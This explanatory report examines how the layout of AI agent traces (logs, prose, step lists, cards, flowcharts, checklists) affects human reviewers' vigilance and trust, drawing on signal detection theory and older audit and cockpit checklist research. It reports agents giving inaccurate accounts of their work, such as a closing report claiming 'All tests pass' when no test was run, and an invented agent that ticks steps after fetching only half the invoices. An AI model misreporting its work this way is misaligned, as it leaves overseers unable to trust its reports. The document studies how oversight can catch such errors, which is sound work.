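# How the layout of AI agent traces affects human reviewers' trust and vigilance

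## What is an agent trace, and in what forms do people see it?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps by calling outside programs, or tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a database. People use agents to fix software bugs, compare prices, fill in forms and do routine office work, often with nobody watching. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set working criteria for the 30 products it catalogued instead of choosing among existing definitions. A system had to act with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by splitting it into smaller ones, use tools to change something outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. As a practical test, it had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own.

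A tool call is one request by the agent to an outside program, with its arguments and result. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, a model either generates a response or requests a tool call when a program queries it. The model produces only text, so if it requests a tool call, the surrounding software, which developers call the scaffold, runs the tool and passes the output back to the model. The cycle then starts again, which is how runs get long. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 coding-agent sessions by real developers and found a median of 59 tool calls per session.

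A trace is the record of an agent's run that a person gets to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) lists its usual contents, which include the planned steps, descriptions of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, citations and screenshots. The display format is how this content is presented, for example as a paragraph, a list or a diagram. The same run can appear as ten screens of log lines or as four ticked items, and it is not obvious which makes a person more likely to notice the agent's mistakes.

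### From log to screen

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe three records that a coding agent leaves. The agent writes a plan before it starts and a report after it finishes. While the agent works, the scaffold stores its tool calls in a log that the agent doesn't write. People see a reduced version of these records on screen, and every stage of the reduction leaves something out.

Even the log doesn't record everything. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require the name of each operation and, if it failed, the type of error, but the instructions given to the model and the chat history sent to it are opt-in. A log kept on the default settings can therefore show that a call ran but omit the text that led to it.

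Software then groups the events into steps. GitHub's *Introducing the Agents tab in your repository* (January 2026) announced that Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, now groups similar tool calls to reduce noise. Grouping can hide the number and order of individual calls. For example, six searches, five of which found nothing, may look like one search.

Each step also needs a label. Some displays copy it from the log. Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, documents the pattern "execute_tool" followed by the name of the tool. Such labels are dull to read and don't show whether the call achieved its purpose. In other displays the agent writes the label. "Retrieved March invoices" is much easier to read, but it is the agent under review claiming its own success. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, eight of them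 software engineers, who questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries and preferred displays grounded in actions they could observe. This is evidence about what people want from a trace, not about whether they would catch more errors with it.

Collapsing part of a trace hides detail from the first view but keeps it in the record. When Copilot delegates work to a helper agent, the helper's activity is now collapsed by default behind a short status display, according to GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, collapses tool results until the user clicks on them, and Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, a design document for a rival tool, describes a similar setup with a key to expand them. In a February 2026 Hacker News thread, one user complained that recent updates made it harder to see which files Claude was reading,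 which had been the cue to step in early with more context. bcherny, who works on Claude Code, replied that the old file listing was still available in "verbose" mode. That is true, but a reader has to suspect a problem with a step before opening it.

Summaries leave out the most. Claude Code's "focus" view shows only the user's last prompt, one line about the tool calls and the final response. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent's closing report covered about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median report contained four claims about 59 tool calls. Unsupported claims are more troubling, such as "All tests pass" from a session in which the agent had never run a test.

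### The main display formats

The raw log is the least processed format. According to GitHub's *Track Copilot sessions*, developers can print a Copilot session's log from the command line or stream it live. Claude Code can write out a whole conversation with every tool output expanded. A prose account is usually the agent's closing message. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also designed a linked version of the prose account, in which clicking an underlined phrase opens the corresponding screenshot.

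Step lists show the plan or the actions as a sequence of items, often with a status mark. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for overseeing agents that use a browser, lists plan steps with the individual actions under them, and each step collapses into a summary. ChatGPT's agent lets users switch between an activity view of its reasoning and actions and a view of its desktop, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, and OpenAI keeps the screenshots with the conversation. Google (2025) launched its coding platform Antigravity under the slogan "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". Artifacts are documents that the agent produces for the reviewer, such as task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, and Real Python's *Google Antigravity* describes them as a continuing part of the product. Google rightly argues that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious, but a task list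 written by the agent is the kind of evidence that the users interviewed by Yan and colleagues tended to doubt. A screenshot is different because the agent does not write its contents.

A tool-call card is a small box that shows one tool call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the tool's name, its input, its output and the time it took as worth displaying. It recommends a compact card that shows the name, a one-line summary of the input and a status (running, success or error), and hides the rest, including the output, until the card is expanded.

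A flowchart shows actions as boxes and their order or dependence as arrows. *Graph of Trace* (2026) builds such a graph while a scientific agent works. Experts gave the graph a mean rating of 4.43 for interpretability and, on a separate question, gave raw dialogues, logs and source code a mean of 2.51 for usability. Neither rating measures how many errors reviewers found.

A requirements checklist lists what must be true for the agent's result to be correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a version that ticks off each requirement and also lists the assumptions the agent made. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source viewer of the same name with a similar feature. An automated manager splits the task into criteria, judges each against the transcript and the files, and produces an audit report.

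Unlike all of these, an approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Magentic-UI shows one before irreversible actions. In Antigravity, the user can comment on an implementation plan or press a "Proceed" button, as Google's tutorial shows. Fitting the action on the screen remains a design problem. In October, Anthropic (2026) changed Claude Code so that users can't approve a call from its list of recently blocked calls if they can't read the call in full, for example because the terminal window is too short.

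### One run in five forms

In an invented example, a company has 83 invoices for March, worth $61,940. Someone asks an agent for the total. The agent calls a tool that returns 50 invoices at a time, receives page 1 of 2, never fetches page 2, and reports a total of $38,410.

| Format | What the reviewer sees | Where the error is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | `list_invoices(month="2026-03")`, then `page: 1, total_pages: 2` and 50 records, then a sum of 38410 | In the two page fields, and in the lack of a second call |
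| Prose | "I retrieved the March invoices and added them up. The total is $38,410." | Nowhere |
| Step list | ✓ Retrieved March invoices<br>✓ Added the amounts<br>✓ Reported the total | Nowhere |
| Tool-call card | Closed: list_invoices, March 2026, success<br>Open: page 1 of 2, 50 records | Only after a click |
| Flowchart | Retrieve invoices → Add amounts → Report total | In no box; at most in the lack of a loop for further pages |

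The tick in the step list comes from the log and shows only that the call returned without an error. A reader will probably think it also confirms the words beside it, which imply that the agent has all the March invoices.

A checklist might not help either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked a requirement as complete whenever the agent's trace described it as complete, even if it was not. "All March invoices included" would then be ticked too. The list of assumptions is more likely to help than the checklist, provided it contains a line such as "assumes that the 50 invoices returned are the full set". If the agent then asked permission to email the total to the finance director, the approval prompt would show the recipient and the figure, but not the earlier step where the mistake was made.

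Prose does poorly in the table only because this paragraph leaves out a key detail. Adding "I retrieved the first of two pages of March invoices" would make the error clear, whether in the paragraph or in the step list.

### Who reads traces

A reviewer is anyone who checks a trace or approves an action from it, and reviewers want different things. Users want to check a result they asked for. The user who asked for the invoice total may know roughly what March usually costs, which helps in checking the total, but may not know that the tool returns its results in pages.

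Developers approve an agent's actions while it works and read its traces to find out why it failed. If a total is wrong, for example, they need to find the step that went wrong. Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers of agent teams for *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* and found that locating errors in long agent conversations was one of their core problems.

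Evaluators read transcripts to judge the model. They may not care about the invoices, and the skipped page interests them as evidence of how the model behaves. Some tools serve people doing related work. *TraceView* (2026) shows researchers a program-repair agent's run as a graph, on which they label each step (for example, as searching or running tests) and the relations between steps. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes a timeline that separates thoughts, actions and tool responses. The benchmark's builders can jump back to an earlier event, edit it and replay the run from there.

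These differences limit how widely a finding applies. A display that helps a developer track down a known failure may not help a user who has no reason to think anything failed.

### What "structure" can mean

Designers often describe a step list or a flowchart as more structured than a paragraph. "Structured" can refer to at least three properties, and changing the display usually alters more than one of them.

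Layout is how a given set of facts is arranged, such as sentences in a paragraph, items in a list or boxes joined by arrows. Content is which facts appear, including whether "page 1 of 2" is shown on the screen. Interactivity is what the reviewer can do with the display, such as expand a card, open a screenshot or rerun a step. The assumptions list in the checklist design mainly changes content, while folding a tool result into a card changes both layout and interactivity.

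Experiments rarely separate these. Zhao and colleagues came closer than most when they compared AgentGUI with an existing dashboard, because both interfaces offered the same categories of information. Their eight participants answered questions about a run 38% faster with AgentGUI. But the interfaces differed in both layout and interactivity, so either could explain the gain. The questions also mostly involved looking up information, and none required participants to decide whether the agent had made a mistake.

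Prose is the natural baseline for isolating the effect of layout. Many people already read traces in this form, since a developer who returns to a finished task typically finds a message from the agent. Prose can also express almost any fact that a list or card can, so a researcher can rewrite a structured trace as paragraphs without changing its content. An agent's ordinary closing report is not a suitable baseline because it omits most of the run. Comparing it with a full set of tool-call cards would mostly measure the effect of having more information.

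The key comparison is between people who see the same facts about the same run, some as paragraphs and others as steps, cards or boxes. It can show which group catches more of the agent's errors, which reflects vigilance, a sustained readiness to notice them. It can also show which group has more trust, the belief that the agent's work is right, and whether that trust is better founded.

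## How can one tell whether a display makes reviewers more vigilant or less?

Suppose a company shows the same agent runs to two groups of staff, as paragraphs to one and as step lists to the other. The step-list group may find the runs clearer, feel surer of its verdicts and flag more of the faulty runs without being more vigilant. People can feel surer without being right more often, and they can flag more faulty runs simply because they flag more runs overall, faulty or not.

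### Trust, reliance and vigilance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with rating scales, while reliance is the act of accepting the agent's work. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and argue for distinguishing the two, because trust ratings don't show whether people accept the right advice. They call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little trust in AI but still relied on it heavily, partly for social reasons.

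Nobody can observe vigilance directly, so experimenters infer it from the errors that reviewers detect, and from whether detection holds up over time.

Asking reviewers which display they prefer is a poor substitute for measuring how well they catch errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of pictured meals with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The AI explained its advice either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Participants recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals, but they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. In a separate experiment, participants predicted the AI's answer instead of judging the meal, and they preferred the similar meals. Preference therefore depended on the task as well as the explanation.

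Reviewers' confidence is also a weak measure of their vigilance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people programmed with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants missed the defect and rated their confidence in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen participants caught one such defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. But people who generally gave themselves higher thoroughness ratings did not check more than others. These ratings may help identify when a particular person was careless, but they are weak evidence about which of two groups was more careful.

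### Separating discrimination from suspicion

The detection rate, H, is the share of flawed traces that reviewers flag. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound traces that they flag. An experiment needs to measure both, because a reviewer who flags every trace catches every error. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the similar example of a memory test that contains only faces the participant has already studied. Someone who answers "yes" every time scores 100%, however good their memory is.

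Signal detection theory handles this by treating each trace as arousing some amount of suspicion. Flawed traces arouse more on average, but the amounts vary and overlap, so the reviewer has to pick a threshold and flag whatever exceeds it. If both sets of amounts follow normal curves with the same spread, H and F yield two separate measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Discriminability, d′, is the difference between reviewers' average suspicion of flawed traces and of sound ones. It is zero when reviewers flag both equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold for flagging relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A positive c means reviewers are reluctant to flag, and a negative c means they flag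 readily.

Two invented displays show why the distinction matters.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Display B | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

For display A, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(10%) is −1.282. Their difference is 1.81, and minus half their sum is 0.38. Reviewers catch more flawed traces with display B but are worse at telling them from sound ones. If reviewers with display A lowered their threshold until they also flagged 30% of sound traces, the model predicts they would catch 90% of the flawed ones.

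B may still be the better choice in some offices, since reviewers may not move their threshold when asked. Among 1,000 traces of which 100 are flawed, reviewers who use B at their actual threshold miss 10 fewer flawed traces than with A and raise 180 more false alarms. B is worth having if a miss does more than 18 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The share of correct answers depends on both how well people can tell signal from noise (d′) and how readily they say yes. Wixted compares a participant with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, who is right 84% of the time, with one who has 98% hits and 50% false alarms and is right 74% of the time. Both have a d′ of about 2, so their scores differ only because the second says yes more readily.

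Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this framework to people who check AI outputs. The cleanest application to traces so far used AI reviewers instead. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, varying the detail of the accompanying trace while keeping the recommendation and evidence fixed. When the evidence didn't indicate which restaurant each review described, going from no trace to a detailed one raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. Detection stayed at 99% or above, sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.42 to 2.66, and the criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.59. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, mostly because the models became more suspicious rather than because their judgement got worse. However, detection was too close to 100% for a trace to improve it much,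 the models could always see the evidence of an error, and people may respond differently.

### Where the threshold should be

A low detection rate isn't necessarily a sign of inattention, because the best threshold depends on how common errors are and what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula, here with p for prevalence, the share of traces that contain an error:

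β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

V_CR is the value of passing a sound trace, and V_H is the value of catching a flawed one. C_FA and C_M are the losses from a false alarm and a miss. A reviewer should flag a trace when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a flawed trace as from a sound one. Under the equal-spread model, the best criterion is c* = ln(β*) / d′. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) simulated several combinations of prevalence and payoffs, and the best criteria in those simulations agree with this expression.

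The table applies the formula to display A. The second column gives how much more is at stake on a flawed trace (V_H + C_M) than on a sound one (V_CR + C_FA).

| Prevalence | Relative stakes | Best c | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 82% | 18% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.22 | 38% | 2% |
| 10% | 20 | −0.44 | 91% | 32% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.54 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.89 | 51% | 4% |

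If one trace in ten is flawed and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, an ideal reviewer misses 62% of the errors. Asking that reviewer to be more careful would do more harm than good. But missed errors and false alarms are rarely equally bad when an agent can delete files or send money, and reviewers often don't know how common errors are or how much harm each kind of mistake does. In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake-ID checks, the prevalence of fakes changed how readily people called an ID fake (the criterion) but had no detectable effect on how well they told fake IDs from real ones (d′). A display that makes errors seem rarer than they are, for example with a column of green ticks, could have the same effect.

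### What other measures add

Localisation means pointing to the step where the error lies. It guards against crediting reviewers who flag an error by luck, as when a reviewer rejects the invoice total because the sum looks wrong but never notices the missing page. Chen and colleagues made a similar check and found that 98% of correct rejections named the criterion that the recommendation violated.

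But a localisation rate doesn't count false alarms, and it depends on how finely the display divides the run. Picking the faulty item out of three is easier than picking the faulty call out of 59, so researchers have to map answers from every format onto the same events. Omissions are also hard to score. The invoice agent's error was a call that it never made, so researchers must decide in advance whether pointing to the first retrieval counts as a correct answer.

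Confidence calibration is the match between how sure reviewers are and how often they are right. Good calibration helps a team send doubtful cases to a second reader, but it doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and still lets many errors through.

Review time is a more direct measure of effort. Participants in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect. Differences in review time between displays are even harder to interpret, because a slower review could result from closer reading or a cluttered screen.

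### Seeded and natural errors

To calculate H and F, researchers must know which traces are flawed, and the easy way is to plant the errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, kept only problems that a model had solved correctly in all six of their formats. They put one error into some of the traces and checked each by hand. They planted errors because natural ones are hard to control across formats. Planting also gives each error a known location, and the original trace can serve as the correct version for comparison.

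Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. An agent that makes an early mistake usually builds on it, so its later steps fit the mistake, whereas editing one step can leave a visible contradiction with the next. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a test that makes planted errors more realistic by modelling them on two types common in machine-written summaries, unsupported additions and omissions. The paper also recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that reviewers who flag anything odd score worse.

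Natural errors are realistic, but someone has to find them first. If the experts who label the traces overlook an error, a reviewer who spots it is scored as raising a false alarm instead of making a hit. A reasonable compromise is to collect real runs that an independent test has shown to have failed, and to render each in every format. Such a collection will still underrepresent the errors that tests miss, which are the ones that most need a human reviewer.

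### How many judgements it takes

Suppose reviewers detect 60% of errors with one display and 70% with another. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of finding that difference and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, with p̄ as their average, is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

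It gives about 356 independent judgements of flawed traces per display. Detecting a difference between 60% and 65% would take about 1,470 such judgements. If one trace in ten is flawed, reviewers have to read about 3,560 traces per display to produce the 356 judgements. An experiment that compares d′ also needs enough sound traces to estimate the false-alarm rate.

Judgements from the same person aren't independent, because some people are better reviewers than others. If each person judges m flawed traces with one display, and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 traces each and a correlation of 0.1, the number of judgements per display rises from 356 to about 676, which requires 68 people per display instead of 36. Having everyone use both displays can reduce the number, since each reviewer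 is then compared with themselves. Reviewers must see different traces in each display, or they will remember the answers, and the pairing of traces with displays must be rotated across people.

Judgements also cluster by trace. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the success rate for finding hidden defects ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Hundreds of judgements on six traces are therefore weak evidence about a seventh, and the analysis has to allow for variation among traces as well as among people. Ignoring the grouping can make evidence look stronger than it is. When Dissanayake and colleagues compared detection immediately after a visible failure with detection one task later, a test that treated tasks as independent gave p = 0.023, and a test at the level of participants gave p = 0.046.

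### Controls for a fair test of format

Every format being compared must contain the same information. If "page 1 of 2" appears on the tool-call card, it must also appear in the paragraph and the flowchart. The information must be equally easy to reach in each format, so the simplest design is to keep everything visible and test folding separately.

The traces being compared should match in length as closely as their formats allow. Lim and colleagues generated each format with a different prompt, and they acknowledge that length, wording and level of detail varied along with structure. Rewriting one trace into several layouts would avoid most of this variation. Boxes and arrows will still take up more of the screen than a paragraph with the same words, so researchers should report scrolling and reading time.

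Errors should be about as common in the test as they are at work, but the test also needs many flawed traces. Making half the traces flawed is an efficient way to compare d′, a measure of how well reviewers tell flawed traces from sound ones, but it encourages a level of suspicion that few reviewers would keep up at work. A sensible programme would compare d′ in a balanced experiment, then run a larger one with rare errors to see where reviewers set their threshold for flagging. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes how d′ can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers raise no false alarms in either half of a session while detection falls from 70% to 50%. The calculated d′ drops by 0.52, even if reviewers only became more reluctant to flag, because the false-alarm rate could not fall below zero.

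Sessions should also be long. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews classic watch-keeping experiments in which detection had reliably fallen after the first half hour. A ten-minute experiment could miss that a display which is engaging at first becomes monotonous by the fiftieth trace. Breaks and feedback reduced or removed the decline in those experiments, so both groups need the same breaks, and no more feedback than real reviewers get. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw their results after three tasks, and their success with hidden defects then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the rise, but few people who approve an agent's work find out so soon what they missed.

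## What did research on displays and checklists find before AI agents?

Decades before there were agent traces to review, researchers compared ways of laying out information and tested whether checklists prevent mistakes. Their participants read account balances, company reports and cockpit panels. Much of this work is relevant to agent traces, but some of the best-known results depend on a person filling in the checklist, and with agents the software often fills it in.

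### Fitting the format to the judgement

Early experiments comparing graphs with tables gave inconsistent results. In 1991 the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed a theory called cognitive fit to explain them. Under this theory, the better format is the one that matches the judgement the reader has to make. A reader builds a mental picture of a problem from both the display and the task. If the two match, there is "no need to transform the mental representation", as Vessey put it (quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*). If they don't, the reader has to translate one into the other, which takes effort and can cause mistakes.

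The theory separates spatial tasks, which concern relationships in the data, from symbolic tasks, which concern exact values. Vessey and Dennis Galletta tested it with a year of deposits and withdrawals, shown as a graph or as a table. *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces their materials. A graph suits a spatial question, such as whether deposits grew faster than withdrawals, and a table suits a symbolic one, such as how much was withdrawn in June. Both displays held the same figures, so their study comes closer to a fair test of layout than most comparisons of traces do.

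*Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making* (1998) extended the theory to maps. When a task depended on which areas bordered each other, people with a map decided faster and more accurately than people with a table. When the task involved no such relationships, people with a map were still faster but less accurate. A display can therefore make a review faster but less accurate, which is a reason to be cautious about results like the 38% time saving with AgentGUI.

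In the invoice example, the reviewer has to compare the label "Retrieved March invoices" with a tool output that contains "page 1 of 2" and 50 records. This comparison depends on exact words and values, so under cognitive fit theory, text or a table should suit it better, and a flowchart should add little. A flowchart should work better when the mistake is in how steps relate, for instance if the agent emailed the total before checking it or kept repeating a call that had already failed. No single format is therefore likely to suit every kind of error. The missing page involves both exact values and the relation between steps, because the evidence is a value in one output and the absence of a later call.

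These predictions go beyond what the graph and table experiments tested, because participants in those experiments had a definite question to answer. A reviewer often has only a vague one, such as whether the run went well, and has to work out which comparisons to make. Cognitive fit explains why a comparison is easy or hard once someone has decided to make it.

### Keeping the evidence beside the claim

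In *Proximity compatibility principle* (1995), Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell advise designers to put displays close together if people need them for the same task or mental operation. A reader who has to combine two pieces of information must remember one while looking for the other, which gets harder the further apart they are. But crowding items together makes it harder to concentrate on one alone. Designers can also link items in other ways, such as by colour. An earlier report that Wickens co-wrote, *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (1989), examined how spacing and colour affected people's analysis of aircraft stall conditions.

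A folded tool-call card breaks this principle when a reviewer needs to check its label against the output. The output is hidden until the reviewer clicks, and it may then push the label off the screen. A closing report is worse because its claims may refer to events dozens of calls earlier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed linked prose that shortens the distance between claims and evidence by letting reviewers open the relevant screenshot from the phrase that depends on it.

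The principle doesn't favour structure over prose. The sentence "I retrieved the March invoices (50 records, page 1 of 2)" keeps the claim and its evidence together, while a neat step list with tool outputs in a separate panel splits them up. If reviewers in an experiment caught more errors with the sentence, the placement of the evidence would be a more likely explanation than the lack of bullets.

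Placing the output next to the label makes the two easier to compare, but the reviewer still has to compare them. Checklists are meant to address this by giving people a fixed set of things to look at.

### Fraud checklists in auditing

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture. They can look for fraud by working through a list of warning signs, or "red flags", such as managers who press executives hard to meet budgets. Karen Pincus tested a red flags questionnaire in 1989. Auditors who used it gathered the warning signs more completely and more uniformly than auditors without it, according to *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision* (Hayes, 2006). But they were less likely to identify a fraud case correctly, according to a review of the same experiment in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013).

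Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, tested 69 auditors on a real case in which the US securities regulator had taken action over fraud. Some auditors had a standard risk checklist. Separately, some had a standard audit programme, a ready-made set of procedures to build their plan from. Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. Auditors with the standard programme designed procedures that were less effective at finding the fraud, judged against a benchmark validated by a panel of experts. They were also no more willing to consult fraud specialists. A higher risk rating made auditors more willing to consult specialists but didn't lead them to plan better procedures.

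Every participant worked on a fraudulent company, so the experiment measured something like a detection rate but no false-alarm rate. Lower ratings of a single fraud case could mean that the checklist made auditors worse at telling fraud from honest accounts, or that it made them less suspicious of every company. These two problems call for different remedies.

One possible mechanism is dilution. Karl Hackenbrack found in 1992 that auditors gave less extreme ratings of fraud risk when they saw irrelevant evidence mixed with relevant evidence. A long standard list includes many items that are irrelevant to the case, and auditors may count each untroubling answer slightly in the company's favour. Another possibility is that auditors neglect what isn't on the list. A trace could have both effects, because dozens of calls that went well surround the one that didn't, and the error may be a step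 that nobody listed.

Van Rinsum and colleagues tested whether a list confirming one thing makes people more lenient about another. They gave 55 auditors at a Big Four firm in the Netherlands two cases of aggressive accounting, neither of which explicitly broke the rules. In one, the company lowered its profit through its treatment of a patent that had lost value. In the other, it raised its profit through the way it counted revenue from a construction contract. Half of the auditors first went through a checklist of whether the accounts included each required disclosure, which had no bearing on whether the accounting method was acceptable.

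| Case | Mean acceptability with checklist | Mean acceptability without |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | 6.22 | 4.21 |
| Construction contract | 5.78 | 4.21 |

Auditors gave their ratings on an eleven-point scale, and the differences were large, roughly one standard deviation for the patent and 0.85 for the contract. They were larger among auditors who answered to the company's management than among those who answered to an independent audit committee. The published version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2018), proposes that using the checklist makes auditors less critical. If so, the auditors didn't notice the change, since all four groups reported looking at the accounting critically, and those with the checklist felt as able to judge objectively as those without.

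This is probably the closest thing in the older literature to a green tick beside "Retrieved March invoices". The tick accurately shows the call's status, and it may make the reader less concerned about whether the invoices are complete. But the experiment's cases were deliberately ambiguous, with no single right answer, so it shows greater leniency rather than more mistakes. It also had no case with uncontroversial accounting for comparison.

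Other audit experiments found benefits from decision aids. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite one in which auditors with a questionnaire about internal controls identified more weaknesses. In another they cite, an aid that made auditors consider the harm a favourable opinion could do led them to insist on a write-down that the client opposed. In *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) argue that the poor results come largely from generic lists whose items each auditor combines by personal judgement. They recommend fitting the list to the client and combining the answers with a formal model.

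A 1997 experiment by Martha Eining and colleagues gives this argument some support. Auditors with a plain checklist were no better at assessing fraud than auditors with no aid. Those with a statistical model did better, and those with an expert system, which led them through a dialogue, did best. Hayes links the expert system's advantage to the auditors' greater willingness to rely on its output.

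Checklists seem to work well when each item is a finding in its own right, such as a weakness in internal controls, and poorly when the reader must combine many weak signs into one verdict. "Did the agent fetch every page?" is the first kind of item, and "Is there anything unusual about this run?" is closer to the second.

### Items answered without looking

Pilots set the aircraft's controls for each stage of a flight and use a checklist to confirm the settings. Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, about 140 hours of flying, and published their observations in *Cockpit Checklists* in 1993. The paper describes two ways to run a list. With a do-list, the pilot reads an item and then carries it out. With challenge and response, the pilots first set the controls from memory, and then one reads out each item while the other verifies it. The second method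 protects against error by separating the check from the work and by involving two people. A do-list has no separate check, so a skipped item can easily go unnoticed.

In practice crews often lost both protections. Pilots gave the correct response as soon as they heard the item, without looking at the control. The pilot reading the list kept looking at the card instead of cross-checking. Some read out several items at once and got the answers back together. On some night flights a pilot took the card out of its slot but never turned on a light to read it. When lists were long, crews were tempted to set the controls while reading, which turned the check into a do-list. Degani and Wiener did not intend their observations as statistical estimates, so the observations show that these habits existed but not how common they were.

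For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman sat behind the pilots on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded 899 deviations from procedure, however minor, of which 194 involved checklists. Responding without looking was one of the two most common types of checklist deviation. Crews caught and corrected 35% of deviations in the primary procedures, such as setting the controls, but only 14% of those in checklist use, and they caught only one of 113 omitted verifications.

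That last figure probably reflects whether a mistake leaves visible evidence. A wrong setting eventually shows up on an instrument or in the aircraft's behaviour, but a skipped check looks the same as a check that found nothing wrong. Likewise, when a reviewer approves a trace without opening it, the approval looks the same as one given after a careful read that found no problems.

Cockpit checklists are still useful. One airline's lists contained 197 items and responses, and Dismukes and Berman put the rate of deviation per opportunity at well under 1%. In the flights whose consequences they assessed, 89% of deviations had no discernible outcome beyond slightly weaker safeguards. But the rare failures can be severe. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports that five of the 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that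 investigators attributed mainly to crew error involved a critical task that the crew forgot and the checklist didn't catch.

A short answer can also imply that someone checked more than they did. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) imagine a captain who hears "Pressurization?", looks at the landing altitude dial and replies "Set" without checking the other switches on the panel. The Flight Safety Foundation, which published the article, compares this sequence to the 2005 Helios Airways accident, in which the cabin failed to pressurise and the pilots lost consciousness. A trace label such as "Retrieved March invoices" has the same weakness as "Set", because it covers several conditions and checking one can seem to confirm them all.

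### Structured records in medicine

In a 2009 experiment, Annette Johnson and colleagues had trainee radiologists dictate reports on brain scans as prose, and later had some of them enter their findings in a template using structured reporting software. The structured reports were less accurate and less complete than the dictated ones. The experiment tested only one product, and a better template might have produced better reports.

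It also measured the people who wrote the reports. It did not test whether a second doctor would spot a mistake more readily in a template or in a paragraph, which matters more for reviewers of traces. The result is still relevant to how agents write traces, because a form can affect what its author records. If a trace template has a field for "status" and none for "pages remaining", the agent may omit that crucial detail, and then no layout can show it to the reviewer.

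### Automation complacency and automation bias

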